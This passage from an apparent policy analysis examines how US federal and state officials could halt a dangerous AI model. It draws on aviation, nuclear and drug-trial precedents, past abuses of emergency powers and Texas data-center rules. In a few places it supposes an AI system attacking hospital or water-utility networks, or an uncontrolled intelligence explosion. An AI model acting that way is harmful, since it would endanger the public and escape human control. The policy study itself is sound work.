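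On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. Alaska grounded its 65 planes of that model before the government told it to. The next day, it cleared 18 of them, whose plugs it had recently inspected, to fly again, according to Flightradar24's *737-9 MAX grounding timeline*.

Later on January 6, the FAA found an unsafe condition and issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024), which grounded 171 aircraft, by the FAA's count (2024). The directive bound owners as soon as they received it. The FAA formally published it on January 18, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), before taking public comments.

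Unlike the 2019 order, this directive allowed each plane to fly again once its owner had inspected it and corrected any problem. But airlines still needed an inspection method that the FAA would accept. After reviewing a first batch of 40 inspections, the agency approved a method on January 24 that required airlines to check particular bolts, guide tracks and fittings. Alaska expected to fly a few of the planes that Friday, according to Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024).

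The FAA may have learned from 2019, but the 2024 case was also easier. The missing panel left a hole in the fuselage, the damaged plane had landed in the United States, and mechanics could look for the same defect on every other plane. The flaw behind the 2019 grounding was in how software, a sensor and pilots worked together, and investigators had to infer it from wreckage and tracking data. A dangerous AI model would usually be more like the 2019 case. Congress should not assume that an AI agency could find the problem in a day or approve a fix in three weeks.

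### Nuclear orders and the bar on stays

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a company to change or stop what it is doing because of a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions." The company can normally contest the order before it takes effect. But *Orders*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the Commission make an order take effect immediately if it finds, and gives its reasons, that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was willful.

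The company has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. It can also ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The company must support this request with sworn statements or other evidence. The NRC's staff then have five days to respond and must persuade the presiding officer that they have adequate evidence. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to divide the burden of proof this way.

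In other ways the rule strongly favors the government. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the company's request. If the officer rules for the staff, that is the agency's final decision on the request. A ruling for the company does not take effect until the Commission reviews it, so the company may have to stay closed even after winning. The presiding officer must rule "expeditiously," but the rule sets no deadline, and the full hearing can be delayed for good cause.

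When the NRC proposed the accelerated hearing, it argued that the procedure properly balanced private and government interests. That seems right for a damaged reactor, since reopening it too early could hurt thousands of people and keeping it closed mostly costs money. The same balance is harder to defend if nobody agrees on how dangerous the halted system is. An AI law could keep the bar on suspending an order but give the reviewer a fixed deadline, as the aviation rules do.

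The NRC's rule also has no general test for restarting. The company must do what its own order requires, so a badly written order could leave it unsure how to qualify to restart.

### Clinical holds

The FDA's power is the most routine of the three. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also impose a hold on a trial that has already begun.

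One ground for a hold is that patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury." Another, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, is that the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. The FDA can therefore block a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. A similar ground in an AI law would let officials stop a training run whose developer had skipped its safety tests, but it would also let them keep demanding more tests from a company they disliked.

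The FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018) delegates the power to impose a clinical hold to the director of the division reviewing the drug, so a specialist can act without waiting for the head of the agency. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, staff first try to settle the problem with the company. Some commenters wanted 48 hours' notice before a hold, and the agency responded to them in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987). The rules still don't guarantee this notice. The division director can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to send a full written explanation.

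When the FDA puts a hold on a running drug trial, no new patients can join. Existing patients normally come off the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. Officials would need the same discretion if they halted an AI model that hospitals were using.

The FDA has the clearest procedure for restarting a halted trial. The agency lists the problems in a letter, the company responds to each one, and the agency has 30 days to decide. If the response is incomplete, the agency must say so within 14 days, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). Even if the FDA misses the 30-day deadline, the company can't resume until the agency tells it to. This protects patients when the agency is slow but leaves the company with little recourse.

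A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, but *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the hold rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, creates no special way to appeal to an outside judge. If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive. An AI law would do better to combine the FDA's restart procedure with the faster outside review that pilots get.

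### Why companies obey

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX was two pages long. The agency could keep it that short because it already had a long relationship with the companies involved.

Licensing is the most important part of that relationship. Airlines, reactor operators and drug developers all need permission to begin, so the agency knows who they are and roughly what they are doing. In 2024 the FAA could send its directive to every known US owner of the plane. Licensing also lets the agency make a serious threat. The 2019 order mentioned penalties of up to $13,333 per flight for individuals and small businesses, but an airline could lose its certificate and therefore its whole business. When Boeing was ready to restart, the FAA already had a process for approving aircraft designs.

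Agencies also employ people who know the technology. The FDA division that imposes a hold has already studied the drug, and the NRC keeps inspectors at operating nuclear plants. Such experts can still lack the data and up-to-date guidance they need. The inspector general found that the FAA lacked measurable data on how pilots react in abnormal situations and had gone more than a decade without updating its guidance on assessing risk after an accident.

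These agencies receive much of their evidence routinely. Drug developers must promptly report serious and unexpected side effects, and aircraft leave tracking data on every flight. Officials can also check that companies obey, because a grounded plane is hard to fly in secret. A banned training run would be harder to detect, since it looks much like any other work inside a data center.

Companies cooperate with these orders partly because they will need the regulator's approval later. Boeing couldn't sell its redesigned 737 MAX without the FAA's approval, so it had little to gain from fighting a grounding it had recommended. In January 2024 the FAA also refused to let Boeing expand production of any 737 MAX model, which gave the company another reason to fix its factories quickly.

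### Which of these exist for AI

No US agency licenses frontier AI. Driverless cars are a partial exception and show how much difference a license can make. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian. The federal auto safety regulator applied a milder remedy to Tesla's Autosteer feature. Perez notes that the "recall" of two million cars was a software update and that every car stayed on the road.

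Some of the expertise and data already exists. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first made voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by May 2026 it had added Microsoft, Google and xAI. State laws cover some serious incidents. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. These evaluators would be the closest thing AI has to resident nuclear inspectors, but a company that volunteers for inspection can also end it, perhaps just when the inspectors find something alarming.

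AI companies want the government's goodwill, as OpenAI showed when it delayed GPT-5.6. But a company close to a breakthrough may care less about its next government contract than Boeing cared about its next approval.

### A halt without a license

Congress has given agencies some emergency powers that do not depend on a license. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop for up to 60 days if going to court first isn't practicable. Under workplace safety law, by contrast, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Labor Secretary ask a court to intervene.

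A halt power without licensing is possible, and it could work against a released model from a large company that was willing to obey, as the June 2026 order did. It would work badly against an undisclosed training run, because regulators can't see a model's abilities from outside a data center the way they can often measure pollution from outside a factory. Another problem is that an unlicensed AI developer could legally resume the halted work once a 60-day order lapsed, whereas a drug developer stays on hold until the FDA is satisfied.

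Congress could get much of the benefit of licensing without licensing every developer. It could require companies to register their largest training runs, share safety test results and admit government inspectors. If officials halted a run or a model, the company would need their approval to restart it, under a procedure like the FDA's. In effect, only halted systems would need a license. Licensing every developer would not guarantee safety either, since the FAA had approved the 737 MAX before its two crashes. The narrower approach would still require an agency with enough experts to judge a repair, and Congress would have to fund that agency before the first emergency.

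## Emergency powers used for other purposes or never ended

Officials who can stop a company before hearing its objections may be tempted to use that power against a company they dislike, or to keep using it after the danger has passed. Pretextual use, where the stated emergency is not the real purpose, is hard to prove because it depends on motive. It is easier to see when a power has outlasted its emergency. American officials have misused emergency powers in both ways, often under laws that already contained some of the safeguards people now want for AI.

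### Nixon's wage and price controls

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the President issue whatever orders he considered appropriate to stabilize prices, rents, wages and salaries. It had no trigger, so he didn't have to find that an emergency existed. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, had said he didn't want this power and didn't intend to use it. The Democrats who controlled Congress passed the act anyway, partly so they could blame him for inflation if he left the power unused.

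On August 15, 1971, exactly a year after signing the act, Nixon froze nearly all wages and prices for 90 days. Inflation was below 5 percent, lower than when the act passed. He had an economic reason, since he also stopped foreign governments from exchanging dollars for gold that evening, and a weaker dollar would push prices up. But Burton Abrams and James Butkiewicz, two economists who studied the White House tapes, concluded that he acted largely to win the 1972 election. The freeze was popular, and he won re-election easily.

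Looser controls followed the freeze, and some lasted until the act expired in April 1974. Congress had given the President this power partly because it expected him not to use it. Supporters of an AI halt power would make the same mistake if they accepted a vague law because they trusted the officials in office at the time.

### Emergencies that nobody ended

In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency for forty years. Four emergencies were still in force, over the banking crisis of 1933, the Korean War, a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together they allowed the President to use about 470 special provisions of law.

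Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this from happening again. The President must now name the laws he is using, and an emergency lapses after a year unless he gives notice that it will continue. Every six months, both chambers are supposed to consider whether to end each emergency. The original act let them end one by concurrent resolution, which a President cannot veto.

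The Supreme Court made that check unusable in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision, and the House did. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that nearly 200 other laws contained similar provisions. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against his wishes.

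In February 2019, after Congress refused most of the money President Trump wanted for a border wall, he declared an emergency to get the money another way. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, adding that he wanted to build the wall faster. Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

Around fifty US national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency. Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions, which may need to last for decades, so their age alone doesn't prove abuse. Their age does show that an annual deadline achieves little if one person can extend it with a signature.

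### Title 42 at the border

A 1944 law in Title 42 of the US Code allows health officials to keep people out of the country to prevent a disease from spreading from abroad. On March 20, 2020, the CDC used it to let border officers expel migrants immediately, without the usual chance to ask for asylum. Officers carried out about 2.8 million expulsions before the policy ended on May 11, 2023. That figure counts many people more than once because they tried to enter again after being expelled.

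There is strong evidence that disease was not the main motive for the order, although COVID-19 was a real emergency and could plausibly spread in crowded border stations. Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser on immigration, had looked for ways to use health powers at the border before the pandemic. According to press reports in 2020, CDC specialists refused to support the order, and Vice President Mike Pence told the agency's director to issue it anyway. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-ranking official, later told congressional investigators that most of the evidence at the time didn't support the policy. The order also exempted US citizens, permanent residents and truck drivers, who could carry the virus just as easily.

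President Biden kept the policy for more than two years. When the CDC tried to end it in 2022, states sued because they expected more migrants to cross, and a federal judge blocked the change because the agency had skipped public comment. In a 5–4 vote, the Supreme Court later kept the expulsions going for several more months. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis."

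By then, some people supported the policy for reasons unrelated to health. A halt on one AI company would also quickly attract supporters with other motives, because every month it lasted would help the company's rivals.

### The coal plants that could not close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run in wartime or when "an emergency exists" because of a shortage of electricity or some other cause. The department issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, it has issued 61 in the last two years. Many of the recent orders keep old plants from retiring.

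The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged replacements, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has since renewed the order six times, and the seventh order runs until February 12, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

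Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that having such plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives." Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was ever needed to avoid a blackout. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* lists the orders among a series of measures to help the coal industry, including a plan to spend nearly $700 million on coal-fired plants and exports. Utility Dive reports that at a May 2026 hearing, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what kept the power from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary."

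In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department had exceeded its authority. Pillard's opinion limits the power to a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. The department had relied on a national reliability report, but that report found that the region had adequate resources for periods of peak demand. The department's other argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, concerned a problem for ordinary planning. The court did allow officials to act against a distant danger if only immediate action can prevent it. National Law Review gives the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that threatens a serious outage in three years. A carefully argued AI halt might meet that test.

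The ruling didn't close the plant. The judges vacated only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, though CBS News described the seventh order as defying the court. Each renewal is a new order that opponents must challenge separately. By August 2026 Michigan's attorney general had filed five requests for reconsideration with the Department of Energy and four petitions in court, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order* (2026).

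The department has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. West Virginia and other states support the request, arguing that the ruling limits the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (quoted in Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). On November 18, Michigan and the environmental groups urged the court to refuse. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

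### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a security law can be used against an American AI company, though nobody has yet used a halt power to punish one. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for "all lawful use," and Anthropic refused. In social media posts on February 27, 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3. The department then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in department work.

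One of the two laws the government relied on, a 2018 procurement law, already has several of the safeguards proposed for an AI halt. The head of the agency must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, but the agency may postpone both if the matter is urgent, as Hegseth said it was. The supplier can then challenge the decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

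Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California rejected the designation under the other law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary." She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance.'"

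A month later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law covers the danger that someone might sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it, even if the developer means no harm. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's views on regulation.

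The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an army needs to know its tools will work. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. But the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without declaring this one a security risk. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the phrase "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since the words before it describe sabotage and malice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on the majority's reading, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk.

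Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the designation was a pretext, because Hegseth had announced it four days before he made the formal determination. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as calling this "conclusion first and justification later." The government's continued use of Claude after the designation also made the risk look less urgent, but this did not persuade the judges.

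Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the same court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

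The case matters for an AI halt whichever court is right. If Judge Lin is right, officials used a security power to punish a critic. If the appeals court is right, officials may lawfully use such a power to settle a contract dispute, as long as the statute is broad enough.

### How someone could misuse a halt power

H.R. 9917 invites a similar argument, because its definition of loss of control depends on what the "developer or operator" intended. If a developer trained its model to refuse to select targets, a refusal would be what the developer intended but not what the military operator intended. A Homeland Security Secretary could then try to call the refusal a loss of control and order a shutdown. Congress could prevent this by stating that restrictions a developer has chosen and disclosed do not count as an incident.

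A halt could also favor one developer over another. If two laboratories were equally advanced, halting training at one for two months could decide which led the industry. The threat of an order might be enough to influence a company, which could soften its criticism or accept contract terms it disliked to avoid a shutdown. Courts would then have no order to review.

### Time limits and renewal

Short time limits did little to restrain officials in these cases because they could usually renew their own orders. The coal orders last 90 days each, and the Campbell plant is on its seventh. Short limits can even weaken court review, because an order may expire before any judge rules on it. The ruling on the first Campbell order, which lasted three months, took almost sixteen months. An AI law should let a court reviewing an order also review its renewals, and should forbid officials from reissuing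 an order that a court has found unlawful unless they have new evidence.

Requiring emergency powers to expire unless Congress votes to renew them would be a much stronger check. It would have ended the 2019 border wall emergency, which majorities in both chambers opposed. It would also avoid the problem created by *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which left Congress needing a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency over a president's veto.

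But requiring Congress to vote on extensions does more to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent than to stop their use on a pretext. The Economic Stabilization Act was originally due to expire in early 1971. Congress extended it repeatedly, both before Nixon used it to impose wage and price controls and afterward, while the controls were popular. Congress let the act lapse only after voters had turned against the controls. Legislators might be just as willing to prolong a halt on an unpopular AI company.

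A strict expiry rule could end a halt that the country still needs if Congress is deadlocked, in recess or under heavy lobbying when the order runs out. A company that expected the order to lapse would have less reason to repair its model. People who fear an intelligence explosion can fairly say that one mistaken restart would be worse than several unnecessary extensions.

Congress can reduce this risk in two ways. It can guarantee itself a quick vote that a minority of senators can't block, as the National Emergencies Act already does for resolutions to end an emergency. It can also set different rules for halting one model and halting the whole industry. A halt on one model could continue without Congress if the government persuaded a judge every few months, with current test results, that the model was still dangerous. An industry-wide halt affects companies that have done nothing wrong,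 so it should end unless Congress votes to extend it. This rule might end an industry-wide halt too soon, but without it one administration could keep the industry closed for as long as it liked.

### Equal treatment, published reasons and outside review

A rule requiring equal treatment of similar firms would make favoritism easier to detect. Title 42's exemptions for other travelers were good evidence that the policy was not only about disease. Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse some requests, so such a rule would have forced the Pentagon to explain why only Anthropic's restrictions made a supplier dangerous. House members sought this kind of comparison after the June 2026 order by asking whether the Commerce Department had tested competing models.

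The rule need only require officials to test comparable models within a few weeks and publish any reason for treating them differently. It should not require officials to halt every similar company, because they might then stop careful developers just to look fair. The rule would not help much if one company were far ahead, since no other company would have a comparable model.

Published reasons worked best in the Campbell case. The department had to identify the reports it relied on, and the judges found that those reports didn't support its claim. Reasons were less useful under Title 42, because the CDC's order gave a plausible medical explanation and the evidence of another motive came out only later. The Anthropic determination had a related weakness, since officials wrote it after announcing the result. A halt law could require the finding and the supporting test results to exist before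 any order or public announcement. Officials could withhold dangerous details from the public, but a judge should see them.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can question staff and read internal emails, so they are well placed to uncover a hidden motive. But they are slow. The inspector general's report on the 737 MAX grounding appeared four years after the crashes. They are also not fully independent, since President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in one night in January 2025. Congress could instead give the job to the Government Accountability Office, whose head the President can't dismiss, and require a first report within 30 days of any halt. A critical report would reach the company, the judge and Congress before anyone had to decide on a renewal, though it would not by itself restart a training run.

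## State emergency and utility powers over data centers

If Congress never passes a halt law, a governor might try to stop an AI company by closing its data centers or cutting off their electricity. States have one legal advantage in that their legislatures can regulate almost any local danger under general police powers, whereas a federal agency cannot halt anything without a statute from Congress.

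Texas is the best state for examining the idea. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke ranks it as the country's second-largest data center market, after Virginia. The state has a law for cutting off large electricity users in an emergency, and in August 2026 its governor paused new connections to the grid.

### Senate Bill 6

In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 6*, a law on large electricity users. Most of it applies to new or expanded grid connections at sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts, about as much as a small city. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs most of the state's grid, can reduce these sites' demand in several ways.

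The harshest power is "firm load shed," in which ERCOT orders utilities to cut customers off when supply cannot meet demand. Utilities must be able to do this to any customer that connects to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, apart from certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. ERCOT can also order a large site with its own backup generators to run them or use less power, but only around an energy emergency and after using nearly all the reserves available on the market. A separate program pays companies that volunteer to cut their demand when given at least 24 hours' notice.

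These powers all depend on a shortage of electricity, because Senate Bill 6 is meant to keep the grid running. If an AI system in a Texas data center were attacking hospital networks while the state had power to spare, the law would give nobody grounds to disconnect it.

Even during a real shortage, the law would be a poor way to stop a particular model. A company with enough backup generators could keep computing, and one that had to use less power could turn off its least valuable machines and continue its main training run. The cutoff would also end when the shortage did, no matter how dangerous the model was.

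### Governor Abbott's pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed the heads of ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and the Public Utility Commission, its regulator, to audit all data centers seeking a grid connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward" (Abbott, 2026). Developers had asked for about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid had never supplied more than 91.1 gigawatts at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Many of the projects will probably never be built. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026).

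Abbott relied on the existing rules for connecting to the grid and on companies' failure to answer a survey of their water and power use, which was conducted under a state budget law. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 firms had responded. Abbott did not declare a disaster or cite an emergency statute. Less than three weeks before Abbott acted, Gleeson had told him that the commission would need new legislation to regulate the industry more fully.

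The pause took effect largely because the regulators cooperated. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero," its first joint study of projects of 75 megawatts or more. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that ERCOT then asked the commission to waive several deadlines for good cause. The governor appoints the commissioners, so they had a reason to cooperate. Such cooperation can delay a permit quickly, but it would be a weak legal basis for closing a business that already had one.

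Texas Policy Research's *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions* argues that such decisions belong to the legislature, and that a later governor could do the same to any unpopular industry. The group favors limited government and would probably dislike most halts, but its objection is fair. A directive not based on an emergency law also avoids the time limits such a law would contain.

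The pause has large exceptions. It probably doesn't apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). Abbott also did not order any running data center to stop. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, Oracle counted six of the eight buildings as delivered by September 10. The research group Epoch AI estimates the last two came online around November 1, three months into the pause, though Kern notes that Oracle has not confirmed this.

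The pause could therefore slow the growth of computing power over a year or two, but it would not interrupt a training run. The audit would not help officials find a training run either, because it covers taxes, electricity, water, ownership and effects on neighbors, but not what the computers will be used for.

A second pause was harder to enforce. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers until ERCOT completed its review. Critics soon noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Anyone drafting an AI halt should check for similar automatic approvals.

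The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before ERCOT had published its findings. The pause on grid approvals was apparently still in force in early December, because Abbott had tied it to the unfinished audit. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present it to the commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). By December 3, 95 percent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions. Companies had mostly ignored the earlier survey, so the threat of losing a grid connection seems to have worked. But only six of more than 400 projects were willing to make their answers public.

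Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office on January 19. She has promised a moratorium of her own until lawmakers pass stricter rules. In July her campaign urged Abbott to impose one by emergency executive order, saying in *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that "he has the power to do it today." Whether a governor has that power depends on the state's disaster law.

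### Would an AI danger count as a disaster?

The Texas Disaster Act defines a disaster as the occurrence or "imminent threat" of widespread or severe damage, injury, or loss of life or property from any natural or man-made cause, including epidemics and cybersecurity events. California's Emergency Services Act covers conditions of disaster or of "extreme peril" to people and property that are likely to be too much for any single city or county to handle. It lists cyberterrorism as an example.

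Neither definition requires physical damage to have happened. If an AI system were breaking into water utilities across the state, a governor could very likely declare an emergency under either law. The same is probably true if thieves had stolen a model that could help them make a biological weapon. An intelligence explosion inside a company would be much harder to fit under either definition. Nobody would have been hurt, and a Texas governor would have to persuade a judge that severe harm was imminent, or a California governor that extreme peril already existed, based on forecasts that experts dispute.

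Governors have stretched these laws before. The *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* include declarations of disaster emergencies over a shortage of health workers and over conditions at the Rikers Island jail. Those declarations served mainly to suspend rules that hindered officials, which few people have a reason to challenge in court, but an AI company facing a shutdown would certainly sue.

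The measures a governor can take are also a problem. In a disaster area, the Texas governor can control who enters and occupies buildings. He could send a data center's staff home, but the machines might keep running without them. He can also commandeer private property, which would let the state switch the machines off, though it would owe compensation. California's governor can use all of the state's police power in the affected area, so a direct order to close a building would be easier to defend there, as many business closures were during COVID-19.

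The limits of such powers can stay unclear for years. In 2021, Texas Governor Greg Abbott used the Disaster Act to ban local mask mandates, and several local governments won injunctions against his order, according to a Texas appeals court in *Abbott v. City of El Paso* (2023). The Texas Supreme Court did not side with Abbott until June 2023.

A Texas declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can renew it. A California declaration has no fixed end, though the legislature can terminate it by resolution. Neither law specifies how a company can show that a halted model is safe to restart.

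### What the state AI laws and ballot measures add

State frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. New York's general deadline for those reports is 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315. Perez found that no state frontier AI law lets an official halt a running system.

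The reports could still lead to a halt indirectly. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters and could ask the governor to declare an emergency. This procedure would be improvised and have most of the weaknesses of the federal order against Anthropic. Governor Newsom's November proposal to let authorities restrict automated AI research would be a sounder basis if enacted.

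In November 2026, local voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Blocking a new data center does not affect models running in existing ones.

New York's statewide pause has the same gap. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for building data centers of 50 megawatts or more until it finishes reviewing their impacts, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*.

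### How a company could get around a state halt

Electricity is becoming a less effective way for states to control data centers. Chevron is building a gas plant in Texas to supply Microsoft without using the grid, and a pause on grid connections gives other developers a reason to do the same. A state could still order such a plant to close, but it would need a law other than Senate Bill 6.

Moving the work to another state is even easier, because companies can copy a model's weights far faster than a court can hold a hearing, and large developers already rent computers in several places. If Texas closed one building, the developer could probably resume from its last saved copy elsewhere, although a very large training run might have to wait for enough free processors. Other customers using the building could lose more than the developer.

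A state could respond by ordering the company to stop everywhere, but that order might violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer this doctrine from Congress's power over trade between the states, and it bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. An order to close a dangerous data center inside the state would probably survive if officials treated local and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law applied to sales in California. A California order to stop a training run in Texas, for a model that nobody in California could use yet, would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

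Congress could also override the states. Zhang and colleagues write that overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress, despite President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state AI laws less strict than its own rules. A strong state power to order a halt might survive that version of the bill, but not a broader one.

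Even without a new statute, the federal Energy Secretary might order a utility to keep supplying a closed data center, because section 202(c) covers the delivery of electricity as well as its generation. The recent ruling on the Campbell coal plant would make such an order harder to defend.

### A backstop or fifty switches

The best argument for state powers is that the federal government may fail to act. Congress may be deadlocked, or a President may be too close to the company that needs to stop. A governor could still order machines in the state to shut down, and ERCOT's immediate response to Abbott's letter suggests this could happen quickly. States may also legislate sooner. Lau and colleagues expect them to move faster than Congress on technology after the 2026 elections. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) counts at least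 15 states that have introduced or considered moratoriums or similar limits on data centers. Even if a halt lasted only until the company moved its work, that could take a few days, which might be enough to stop an attack in progress.

Letting each of the fifty governors decide separately whether a model is dangerous would work badly. Few states could hire enough people to test a frontier model, and none controls the classified intelligence that might explain the threat. A company could face contradictory orders, or move its most dangerous work to the state with the weakest rules. Pretextual use would also be a bigger risk, because many voters want data centers closed for reasons unrelated to AI safety, including water, pollution and electricity bills, and a governor could please them by declaring that a local data center was running a dangerous model.

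On balance, states should not decide whether an AI company may continue its research. They should act on their own only against an attack already under way from machines inside their borders, which disaster laws in Texas and California arguably allow now. Otherwise they would be more useful enforcing a federal halt order. Senate Bill 6 already ensures that Texas utilities can cut power to new large sites, and the legislature could add a second trigger for a company that defies a valid federal order. It would have to remove the option of switching to backup generators and write a separate rule for data centers that never use the grid.

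## Who should decide, and how quickly

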